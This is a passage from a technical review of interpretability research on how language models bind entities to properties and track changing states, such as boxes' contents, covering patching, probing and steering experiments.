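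To learn what the heads carry, the team patched them between prompts chosen so that different kinds of information lead to different answers. Suppose the question in one prompt is about the third box, while a second prompt lists boxes holding a document, a pot and a cross, and its question is about the first. If a head carries the object, patching it from the first prompt into the second should make the model output the object in the first prompt's third box. If the head carries a position, the model should output "cross", the third object in the second prompt. Most of the position detectors (14 of 20) and position transmitters (5 of 7) carried position, while all 40 value fetchers carried the object. The model therefore passes along the answer's position before it fetches the answer.

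Prakash and colleagues could not determine what information the structure reader heads encode, and named them after the tokens these heads attend to. The circuit is also incomplete. Removing the seven position transmitter heads reduced accuracy to 2 percent in the isolated circuit but only to 23 percent in the full model, which probably has backup heads. Still, the same 72 heads recovered 88 to 97 percent of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened this mechanism more than replaced it.

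### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete account. It uses short stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if the character could not have seen it being filled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95 percent of these questions correctly, and 92 percent when the story also stated who could see whom.

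Prakash and colleagues describe the computation in terms that programmers use for memory. An address is a label stored next to some content, called the payload. A pointer is a copy of that label kept elsewhere. When an attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, the two match and the head copies the payload to the pointer's position. The researchers call this a lookback, and the model uses two of them to answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?":

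1. The model assigns ordering IDs. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink. The IDs of the characters and containers are present at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
2. It gathers the IDs at the drinks. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains copies of Carla's and the cup's IDs, which serve as an address, next to coffee's own ID, which is the payload.
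3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs through these words to the final token, where they form a pointer by layer 34.
4. In the first lookback, the pointer matches the address at "coffee" and attention brings back coffee's ID. The final token now encodes "the second drink", but not yet which drink that is.
5. This ID then acts as the pointer for a second lookback. Between layers 52 and 56 it matches the same ID at "coffee", and attention fetches the word itself.

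The model processes the story before the question, so it can't compute the answer to every possible question in advance, but it can label the information in the story for retrieval at later tokens.

The main evidence is a set of patching experiments on 80 cases each, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention. In one experiment, the team took the vector at the final token of a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied it into the original story, one layer at a time. When they patched layers after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink. When they patched layers between 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this because the patched vector contained a pointer to the first drink, and the first drink in the original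 story was beer. Patching only a small subspace of the vector had the same effect as patching all of it.

In another experiment, the team tested the addresses by running the same story with its two sentences in reverse order, then copying the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" to the same words in the original. This changed only the ordering IDs of the two words. When asked about Carla's cup, the model now tended to answer "beer", most consistently when the vectors were copied in layers 33 to 38.

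The researchers then changed the IDs at the characters and containers themselves. This had little effect on the answer when the model could recompute the rest, because the address and pointer changed together and still matched. When the researchers also froze the vectors at the drinks, which kept the old address in place, the answer switched to the other drink. This difference is hard to explain unless the model holds two copies of the same information that have to match.

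Models seem to use a third lookback when a story states who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, the model should be able to answer what Bob believes her cup contains. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, the patches worked only when combined, as expected if each changes half of a matching pair. It is less clear what this lookback retrieves, but Prakash and colleagues think it is the observed character's ordering ID.

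They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, patching only whole vectors, and found the same mechanism. They chose all three models for doing well on the task, so the account doesn't describe how weaker models fail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered only 72 percent of the simple questions correctly and 31 percent of those with statements about visibility. In BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct also used pointers to ordered answers, but in different subspaces. A tool that reads the pointer in one kind of story may therefore miss it in another.

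### Position fails in longer lists

Most of these experiments used two entities of each kind, so every entity was either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms*, by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities. In such lists, the model could find the right group with any of three pointers:

- A positional pointer encodes the group's place in the list, such as "second". This is the pointer that the earlier studies describe.
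- A lexical pointer encodes the entity in the question. If the question is about Ann, it leads to whatever the text groups with Ann.
- A reflexive pointer encodes the answer's own identity and leads back to the place where that word appeared. It is a pointer to "pie", for example, and not yet the word "pie" as an output.

In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as these:

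| Prompt | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the final token's vector from the second prompt into the original prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. In the second prompt, Ann is in the second group, so a positional pointer leads to "jam", the second item in the original. A lexical pointer leads to "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. A reflexive pointer leads to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

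In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone when it led to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the model seems to retain an approximate position, such as "around the ninth". Probes also distinguished the first and last groups easily from the others, while the vectors for middle groups overlapped.

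The other two pointers were more precise, and their relative importance depended on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came last, as in "What does Tim love?", the model relied mostly on the lexical pointer. The vector at "tea" could contain an address based on "Tim" because "Tim" comes earlier. For "Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" could not contain an address based on "tea", which comes later. Instead, the model copied a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When processing the question, it retrieved this pointer from the earlier "tea" and used it at the final token to return to "Tim".

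The researchers also tested whether the patch in the reflexive case carried a pointer or the finished answer. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. If the vector had already contained the answer, the patched model would have answered "cod", but it did not. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the earlier result wasn't due to an inability to name things the text hasn't mentioned. In a further test, they stopped the question word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6 percent on questions that need the reflexive pointer, but stayed at 90 percent on questions that rely on the lexical pointer, even when they blocked attention to every entity in the list.

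### How the three pointers combine

The researchers then tried to predict the patched model's choices with a simple formula. For an answer in group i, the score is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that varies along the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and let the lexical and reflexive weights vary with position.

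On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95. A version with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every group the same probability (0.50). This comparison makes the older account look weaker than it is, because the measure penalises a prediction that puts all the probability on one group. The blurred positional pointer alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group. Much of the improvement came from allowing position to be imprecise, and the rest came from adding the other two pointers.

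The pattern held for nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The team tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians, and two of them on all ten tasks, which included laboratory experiments, sports events and entries in a Python dictionary. In the Qwen models, the positional pointer grew stronger with model size. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found an apparently similar curve, strong at both ends and weak in the middle, in one intervention on CodeLlama 13B, although its texts also describe changes to the boxes' contents.

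Padding shorter lists to the length of the longest changed little, so the weakness in the middle comes mainly from the number of entities rather than the length of the text. But putting about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical pointer and almost eliminated positional information in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

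Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* that accuracy on ordinary lists stayed above 98 percent as the lists grew, even though the models relied less on position. Patching forces the pointers to disagree, so it measures which one determines the answer when they conflict. Normally they agree, and an imprecise positional pointer combined with a precise lexical or reflexive one is enough to find the right answer.

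These results count more against the claim that the lookback mechanism's pointers encode only order than against the mechanism itself. The model still matches information at the final token with information stored earlier in the text, but that information can be a position in the list, a word from the question or the identity of the answer.

### Pointers and the placement claim

When a model recalls a fact, it puts the property more or less directly at the entity's position, so the vector at "Jordan" comes to contain "basketball". When the prompt states the fact, a predictable position often holds a pointer to the property instead of the property itself. In the story about Carla, the final token's vector determines the answer from layer 34 onward but does not contain "coffee" until after layer 52.

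A probe trained to recognise "coffee" at the final token could fail in layer 40, even though the vector there already determines the answer, while a probe for "second drink" would be more likely to work. Patching can also mislead if the two prompts list their entities in the same order, because a pointer to the second drink and a copy of the second drink would then produce the same change. The experiments with "beer" and "jam" avoid this problem because a pointer and a copied answer give different results.

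The same applies to "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. The tall character is named", where the answer comes before the property in its sentence, as in "Who loves tea?". With two characters, a positional pointer to the first one could be enough. In a longer list, finding a character in the middle should depend more on a reflexive pointer, which "tall" gets from the name before it. A researcher would examine the same position in both cases, but looking only for order would miss much of what the model uses in the longer list. Whether that position also holds facts about a neighbouring character is a separate question.

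Models do not always use pointers. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in multiple-choice questions that list the options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", before the text to be classified. In Tulu 13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, they replaced only the vectors at the end of each option's text with those from a prompt where the two letters were exchanged. This almost completely changed which letter the model matched with which option. The option texts and their order were the same in both prompts, so a marker for order could not have caused the change. In this task, the vector at the end of the option seems to contain the letter itself.

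## Can one token carry facts about two entities?

In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vector at "cool" can hold Alice's trait as well as Bob's, because Alice's sentence comes before it. The mechanisms described so far don't need this second copy of Alice's trait, since attention can retrieve the trait from her sentence when the model answers a question about her. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, makes the copy anyway but uses it for only some questions.

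### A probe with several slots

An ordinary probe gives one answer per vector, so it can't read two characters' traits from the same full stop. Training a separate probe for each character would solve that, but it wouldn't show whether the model represents "Alice is tall" in the same way at both sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe. It has K linear classifiers, called slots, each of which can learn its own way of reading the traits. It also has a router for each character, which decides how much each slot counts when the probe predicts that character's trait. For a vector h and a character e, the prediction is

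α = softmax(R_eᵀh)

p = softmax(α₁W₁ᵀh + … + α_K W_Kᵀh)

where R_e holds the router's weights and W₁ to W_K hold those of the slots. At Bob's full stop, Alice's router can choose a slot that reads "the previous character is tall", while Bob's router chooses one that reads "the current character is cool". Training adjusts all the weights together, and nothing in it specifies what a slot should mean.

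The training data came from 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. At each sentence's full stop, the probe received the vector from layer 45 of the model's 64 and had to predict the trait of every character described so far.

On prompts not used in training, the probe was almost perfect for the character the text was describing and strong for the previous one. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first in the list, whose trait stayed readable long afterwards. Separate probes for each character and position showed a similar pattern, so the shared slots did not cause it.

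| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These accuracies look low because most of the predictions are about characters two or more places back. A probe that read the current character perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent. If it also read the previous character perfectly, it would score about 46 percent, close to what the models reach with two slots.

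With four slots, the routers consistently assigned one slot to the current character and another to the previous character, regardless of who they were. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "this character is tall" is nearly at right angles to the direction for "the previous character is tall". They also compared the slots' internal structure, meaning which traits each slot represents similarly. That correlation was 0.34, too low for the prior-entity slot to be just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. Both figures come from the probe's weights, so they are indirect evidence of how the model arranges its own vectors.

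The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. A character's slot depended on the order of the descriptions, not on the speaker, so a character described by the user moved into the prior-entity slot during the assistant's next turn.

### Questions that use the previous character

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four intervention experiments, each with 200 trials, to find out what the model does with the second copy. The experiments used lists of six characters, such as one where Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organized.

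In one experiment, researchers asked a model who came after Alice in a list. They made a second list by swapping Alice's and Carol's sentences, so that David, not Bob, follows Alice. They then copied the vectors at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the original. These two sentences have the same words in both lists and stay in third and fifth place, and only the character before each one differs. The patch still raised David's score relative to Bob's. An ordering ID can't explain the change, because neither sentence moved.

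Patching the keys at these sentences had a larger effect than patching the values, so an attention head probably finds Bob's sentence by matching "the previous character is Alice" and then copies Bob's name. Induction heads find an earlier "John" in a text and predict the "Smith" that followed it. The heads in this experiment seem to do the same with whole characters rather than single words.

Another experiment asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits, when none did. Patching would not have worked here. If Alice is uncool and Bob is cool, the vector at "cool" may already contain the conclusion that they conflict, and a patch would copy that conclusion too. The researchers used steering instead. From 1,000 lists, they computed v_prior(x), the average vector at a character's trait word when the previous character has trait x. At Bob's "cool" they then added

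Δ = 0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

This should leave Bob cool while changing the record of the character before him from tall to uncool.

Adding Δ to the input of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. Adding Δ to the keys and values at the same token did not make it report one. Later tokens read Bob's sentence through those keys and values, so this change should have mattered if the model compared the traits only at the end of the prompt. More likely, MLP layers at Bob's own token combine the two traits, and attention later passes on the result. MLP layers don't take input from other positions, so they can do this only if both traits are in the same vector.

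The positive result for the MLP layers is stronger evidence than the lack of an effect on keys and values, because stronger steering might have produced one. The experiment also doesn't identify which MLP layers or neurons make the comparison. In the prompt, the question about opposites came before the list, so the model may not check for conflicts unless asked.

Steering Alice's own trait was less informative. Adding the vector and subtracting it both made "yes" more likely, which suggests that the intervention disrupted the model in general.

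### Questions that ignore the previous character

The other two experiments tested the model on facts about a single character. In one, Alice was funny in the original list and tall in another, and the question was whether the list included anyone tall. Copying Alice's sentence from the other list pushed the model towards "yes". Copying Bob's sentence from that list, where it came after the sentence describing Alice as tall, had virtually no effect.

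In their last experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey swapped Alice's and Carol's traits and asked the model for the tall character's name. As before, patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but patching Bob's and David's did not. They also mention that steering along the prior-entity directions had no effect when they asked the model to recite a whole list.

If the model reads the second copy but gives more weight to Alice's own sentence, that could explain the naming result. It explains the answers about whether anyone is tall less well, because nobody in the original list was tall, so any sign of tallness should have made "yes" more likely. It is also implausible that the short lists lack the copy, because the researchers computed the conflict experiment's steering vectors from short lists, and those vectors changed the model's answers.

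The angle between the slots may explain this. A query that matches "this character is tall" at Alice's sentence would barely match "the previous character is tall" at Bob's. The weak match would also prevent mistakes, since if a head responded to both, the model might answer that Bob is the tall one. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

### One word shared by two subjects

The model usually doesn't need the second copy, since it can find Alice's trait in her own sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore looked for sentences in which one token has to carry two facts: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call it right node raising when two clauses share their final words like this. The word "food" is the first token where the model can connect food to either person, and there it has to connect food to both.

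The researchers wrote 100 variations with four questions each, for a total of 400 prompts. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", where the next word should be "food". The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning that could have let them split the sentence into simpler ones.

Two control conditions tested the same relationships without requiring a single token to hold both facts. The separated version gave each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The flipped version put the shared object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model could store one link at each name. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and also did substantially better on the flipped version than on the original.

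Guessing between the two objects gives 50 percent, but a score well above that can still hide a failure. Suppose a model stores just one of the two links at each object. It then answers half the questions correctly and guesses the other half:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

A model therefore has to score clearly above 75 percent to show that it kept both links. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent errors. When the paper came out in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Within the same family, more capable models did better. The scores leave out trials where the next word was neither of the two objects, which made up to 21 percent of trials for some models.

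The pattern fits a limit on how many links a model can store and retrieve at one token. The controls show that most models can interpret the words correctly and keep four relationships separate. But both controls also replace the unusual grammar, so some errors could come from parsing the sentence rather than from storing two links at one token. Patching the vector at "food" in a model that fails could help distinguish these explanations, but this part of the study covered only outputs.

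For the same reason, it is unknown how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models might combine each person and verb into one vector, such as "Alice prepares", and store two of these vectors at "food". They might also keep each person and verb together in a slot of their own. Or they might put one link at "food" and the other at the full stop, so no token would have to carry both.

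### More positions than the model uses

These results narrow the placement claim. A probe can find Alice's trait at her own sentence and at Bob's, and both positions are predictable, but the question determines which one affects the answer. A fair test of placement therefore has to specify both the question and the position in advance. Some of the positions where a probe succeeds will play no part in a particular answer.

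Other models also spread information about entities beyond the words that describe them. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts that described two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting, and then mentioned one of the objects again. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at this later mention was only 7 percentage points more accurate for that object's colours than for the other object's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model goes back to the source for a colour when a question requires it, as in the lookback mechanism. Their probing result is consistent with this but can't establish it alone.

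The overlap between what a probe reads and what a model uses can be small. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, *Decodability is Not Causality* found only about 12 percent overlap between the features most aligned with a true-or-false probe and those that most affected the output.

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the model had another way to reach the right answer. A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a probe can recover the right one. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 73.9 percent of the cases the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

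*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) found a smaller gap across more models. Its prompts paired eight entities with eight actions, added 64 random tokens and then asked about one entity. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, a probe at the end of the question recovered the right action in about 32 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5 percent for a random pick among the eight. When the researchers changed only the entity in the question, the probe picked the new entity's action about half the time on average, again well above chance, so in most models its output depended on more than which actions the prompt contained. The probe still failed on most of the errors, and in those cases the right pairing may never have been available at that position.

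They then steered the model away from its own answer and towards the probe's, without indicating which was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, while steering by the same amount in random directions repaired far fewer errors. Information that a model leaves unused can therefore help to correct it. However, the repair relied on an outside probe to read the information and on steering to change the answer, so it doesn't show that the model's later layers could have read the information unaided. The repair also depends on the position steered. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the known right answer at the chosen layer repaired only 18 percent of errors, so the vector there had limited control over the model's output.

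## Does a model update an entity's state as the text changes it?

The prompts discussed so far state a property once and never change it, but most texts describe things that change. For example, an ingredient goes into a bowl, or a program gives a variable a new value. The model then has to answer based on the latest state, although the text still describes earlier ones.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a widely used test of this ability. Each text describes seven boxes, which can hold up to three objects each, and then gives up to twelve operations that put, remove or move objects. This is a shortened example with three boxes:

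> The lamp is in Box 0, the pen is in Box 1, the clock and the jar are in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The answer is the pen, the coin and the lamp, in any order. The contents change as follows:

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | lamp | pen | clock, jar |
| Put the coin | lamp | pen, coin | clock, jar |
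| Remove the jar | lamp | pen, coin | clock |
| Move the lamp | empty | pen, coin, lamp | clock |

Earlier evidence that models track such changes was weaker than it looked. In the 2021 study of beakers of coloured liquid, a probe recovered about three quarters of the beakers' states. But Kim and Schuster found that most of those beakers had not changed since the start, and that many others were empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction to drain the beaker. These easy cases made up 87.6 percent of the data. On the rest, the probe was right 3.1 percent of the time.

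On the box task, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5, whose training included much more code, did better than a strong guessing baseline. After seven changes to a box, it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time.

A model could do this task in two ways. It could use incremental tracking, updating a record like the table above after every sentence, so that answering a question only requires a lookup. Or it could leave the information in the earlier sentences uncombined until the question names Box 1, then gather the objects that belong there. Both methods can give the right answer, but they differ in what information should be present at each token.

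### Looking for a running record

Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mainly with CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token of the prompt ("the"). They trained "global" probes to predict which box, if any, each object was in, and "local" probes to predict only whether an object was in the box the question was about.

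On objects mentioned in the text, the global probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy (chance is about 12 percent), while the local probes reached nearly 90 percent (chance is 50 percent). A third set of probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector contained information about the other objects, but this information was not organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

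By the last token, the question has already named a box, so the model might no longer hold a complete record. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box numbers inside each operation, where a running record should include that box's contents so far. These probes found only 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they reported were correct. At the end of the question, the local probes scored 63 and 57 percent on the same two measures. The contents of the queried box are therefore much easier to read after the question.

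CodeLlama-13B is not ideal for this test. In the format used for the probes, it gave a box's exact contents in at most 23 percent of cases, so it might lack a record that better models keep. Llama-3.1-70B makes this explanation less likely, because it was right in 26 to 56 percent of cases in the same format.

A model could also apply the operations only after reading the question, in order, layer by layer. In that case, the contents of Box 1 before the last operation should be easiest to read in an earlier layer than its final contents. The team trained probes for these earlier states, using examples the model had answered correctly. Accuracy was lower than for the final state, but it peaked in about the same layers. Some accuracy is expected even if the model never computes an earlier state, because two states one operation apart share most of their objects.

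The results suggest that the model gathers information from all the relevant sentences in parallel. They show no evidence that it turns one state of the box into the next.

### Adding an object

CodeLlama-13B processes "Put the coin into Box 1" much like "the pen is in Box 1". Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects in the description and another for objects that an operation adds. Both have the four groups of attention heads already known from lists without changes. The circuits share some of the heads that act at the final token, but few of those that act earlier.

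They also use the same subspace to pass on an object's position in the text. The team found a small set of directions at the final token that was enough to redirect the model from one object in the description to another. Patching those directions worked just as well for added objects, and directions found with added objects also worked for the description. An added object therefore gives the model another position to retrieve from, so the model doesn't need to change what it stored about the box.

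Combining information from the two places is harder. On prompts with one added object, CodeLlama-13B's first word was a correct object 91 percent of the time, but the model gave the complete contents only 19 percent of the time. It usually listed only the original objects or only the added one.

### Removing an object

Retrieval alone cannot handle removal, because "the jar is in Box 2" is still in the text after someone removes the jar. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score with and without a sentence that removes something. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score the least, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, but by less, when the removal was from a box the question didn't ask about.

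This suggests a general mark against the object. The team used probes to look for a "remove tag" and found the information at two tokens in "Remove the jar from Box 2": the object ("jar") and the box number ("2"). They then erased what the probes read from the vector at each token. For a single probe direction w, this means subtracting the part of the vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

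Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at the box number did not, even though probes could read the tag there. The model therefore relies on the tag at "jar", which cannot depend on which box the sentence names because "jar" comes before the box number.

When the text moves an object, the model combines the two mechanisms. It tags the object as removed and marks it as present at the number of its new box. The presence mark has to outweigh the removal tag, or the model would treat the object as missing from its new box too.

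The team found signs of global removal in several other model families, including models not trained on code. But they could not find the circuit that later reads the tag. They suspect that a weaker mechanism specific to each box exists alongside the global one.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

In the original box task, each object appears in only one box, so a model can suppress it everywhere and still be right. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt where this shortcut should fail, with 300 examples of each:

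- Wrong box: the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- Two of a kind: Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should keep its pill.
- Put back: the text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows the share of examples where the model wrongly left out the object, and the share of those errors that the team fixed by erasing the tag in the best single layer.

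| Prompt | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The prompts with two pills are the clearest evidence. In the first kind of prompt, a reader might reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong and meant to remove the hat. With two pills, the instruction makes sense, but the model still often removes both pills.

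Erasing the tag repaired most errors of the first two kinds, which supports the claim that the tag caused them. It repaired fewer of the errors made when the text put the object back, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last. The 70B model almost never made this last kind of error, so its 50 percent repair rate comes from only a few examples. Its lower error rates throughout suggest that it relies less on global removal or has a better way of overriding it.

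### Old values compete with new ones

If a model gathers information only when it needs an answer, outdated values can interfere with the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied texts that repeatedly give the same variable a new value. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers on a simple version of this task, 331 were old values of the right variable. Texts of the same length without the updates caused almost no errors.

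The current value was usually still available. In dialogues where people changed their preferences, a probe at the answer position gave it an average probability of 85 percent in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B when the models had answered with an old value. In Qwen, Guo and colleagues also measured how attention divided between the two kinds of value:

old share = attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

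This share was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones, after adjusting for length. To test whether attention caused the errors, the researchers made versions of the failed prompts in which the earlier values belonged to other variables, so they no longer competed. Copying the keys of the old values from these versions into the failed runs closed about half of the score gap between the old answer and the current one. Copying the keys of the current value widened the gap. The errors therefore came mainly from the old values still matching the question, rather than from the model failing to store the new one.

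### Redirecting a question after a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies another kind of change. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the items in Boxes R and S, and the model then has to predict what Box R contains.

A model with a running record would link Box R to the sock as soon as it had read about the swap. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the original links stay in place and the model redirects the question. If i and j are the ordering IDs of the two swapped boxes, a question about box k leads to the object with ID ρ(k):

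ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

For Box R, the redirection changes "first" to "second", and the model fetches the second object, the sock, from the sentence that introduced it.

Patching experiments in Gemma 2 9B support this. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer position, while information about the boxes went through the sentence about the swap. The researchers also patched the full stop after that sentence and then asked about each box. If the full stop's vector held a complete updated record, the patch should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it had a clear effect for only one. Patching the answer position had a stronger effect for every box. This result is less informative, because the model would have the answer at that position by the late layers whichever method it used. A record spread over several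 tokens could also survive a patch to one full stop.

The circuit the researchers found uses 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit chose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of heads. One group of heads in the circuit selects where to read the answer, and it carries the answer's position rather than the object itself. To test this, the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from another prompt, whose answer, "egg", was in the first position. The score of "rabbit", which was in the first position in the original prompt, rose by 6.8, while the score of "egg" rose by only 0.3.

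The researchers found similarly small circuits in Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3 models, but the evidence for matching IDs varies between models. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the ID in either the query or the keys redirected attention, and changing both nearly cancelled the effect, as expected if the two have to match. The same pattern was weak in Gemma 3 12B. In the Llama models, most of the effect came from changing the keys, and changing both did not cancel it.

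### Small models that combine the changes

Transformers can learn to track states through their layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Rearrangements can be combined before anyone knows which objects they apply to. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two always moves the first object to the end:

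ABC → BAC → BCA

Many of the models seem to use this property. In the first layer, each position combines its own rearrangement with the one before it. In the next, it combines that pair with the preceding pair, and so on. If h(t, l) is the combined rearrangement at position t after layer l, then

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by h(t, l − 1)

Each position covers twice as much text with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. Other models first compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identify the correct order among the rest in a similar way.

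Patching and probes both support this account. Patching showed that, with each successive layer, the final answer depended on vectors from a shorter stretch at the end of the sequence. The length of sequence for which probes could read the correct state grew exponentially with each layer. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models applied one rearrangement at a time. They note that their tests could rule out some methods but not prove that a model uses exactly this one. The models were reliable only up to about the sequence lengths they had trained on, and accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

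These models have the current state at every position, but their middle layers mostly carry a summary of recent changes, not a series of earlier states.

### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues suspect the main reason is that operations in the box task name the objects. To know where the coin is, a model only needs the last sentence that says where someone put it. "Swap the items of Box R and Box S" does not name the objects, so which ones move depends on everything that happened before.

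*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) refines this distinction into four kinds of change to a program's variables. From easiest to hardest, a program can set a value once, replace it with a new stated value, calculate the new value from the old one, or copy or swap values between variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

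Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, although both could reason in writing first. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents.

Naming cannot be the whole explanation, because the swaps in Oh and Demberg's prompts do not name the objects either, and the models still seemed to wait for the question. With one swap, however, a single redirection is enough. After n swaps, the model would have to start with the last one and work backwards:

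original position = ρ₁(ρ₂(… ρₙ(k)))

Each redirection depends on the result of the one before it, so the model can't look them all up in parallel. It has to follow them one by one or combine them in groups, as the small models do. Oh and Demberg added a second swap as a distraction, but they leave the study of circuits that handle several swaps to future work.

Training is the other likely reason. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the state s after every rearrangement a, by minimising

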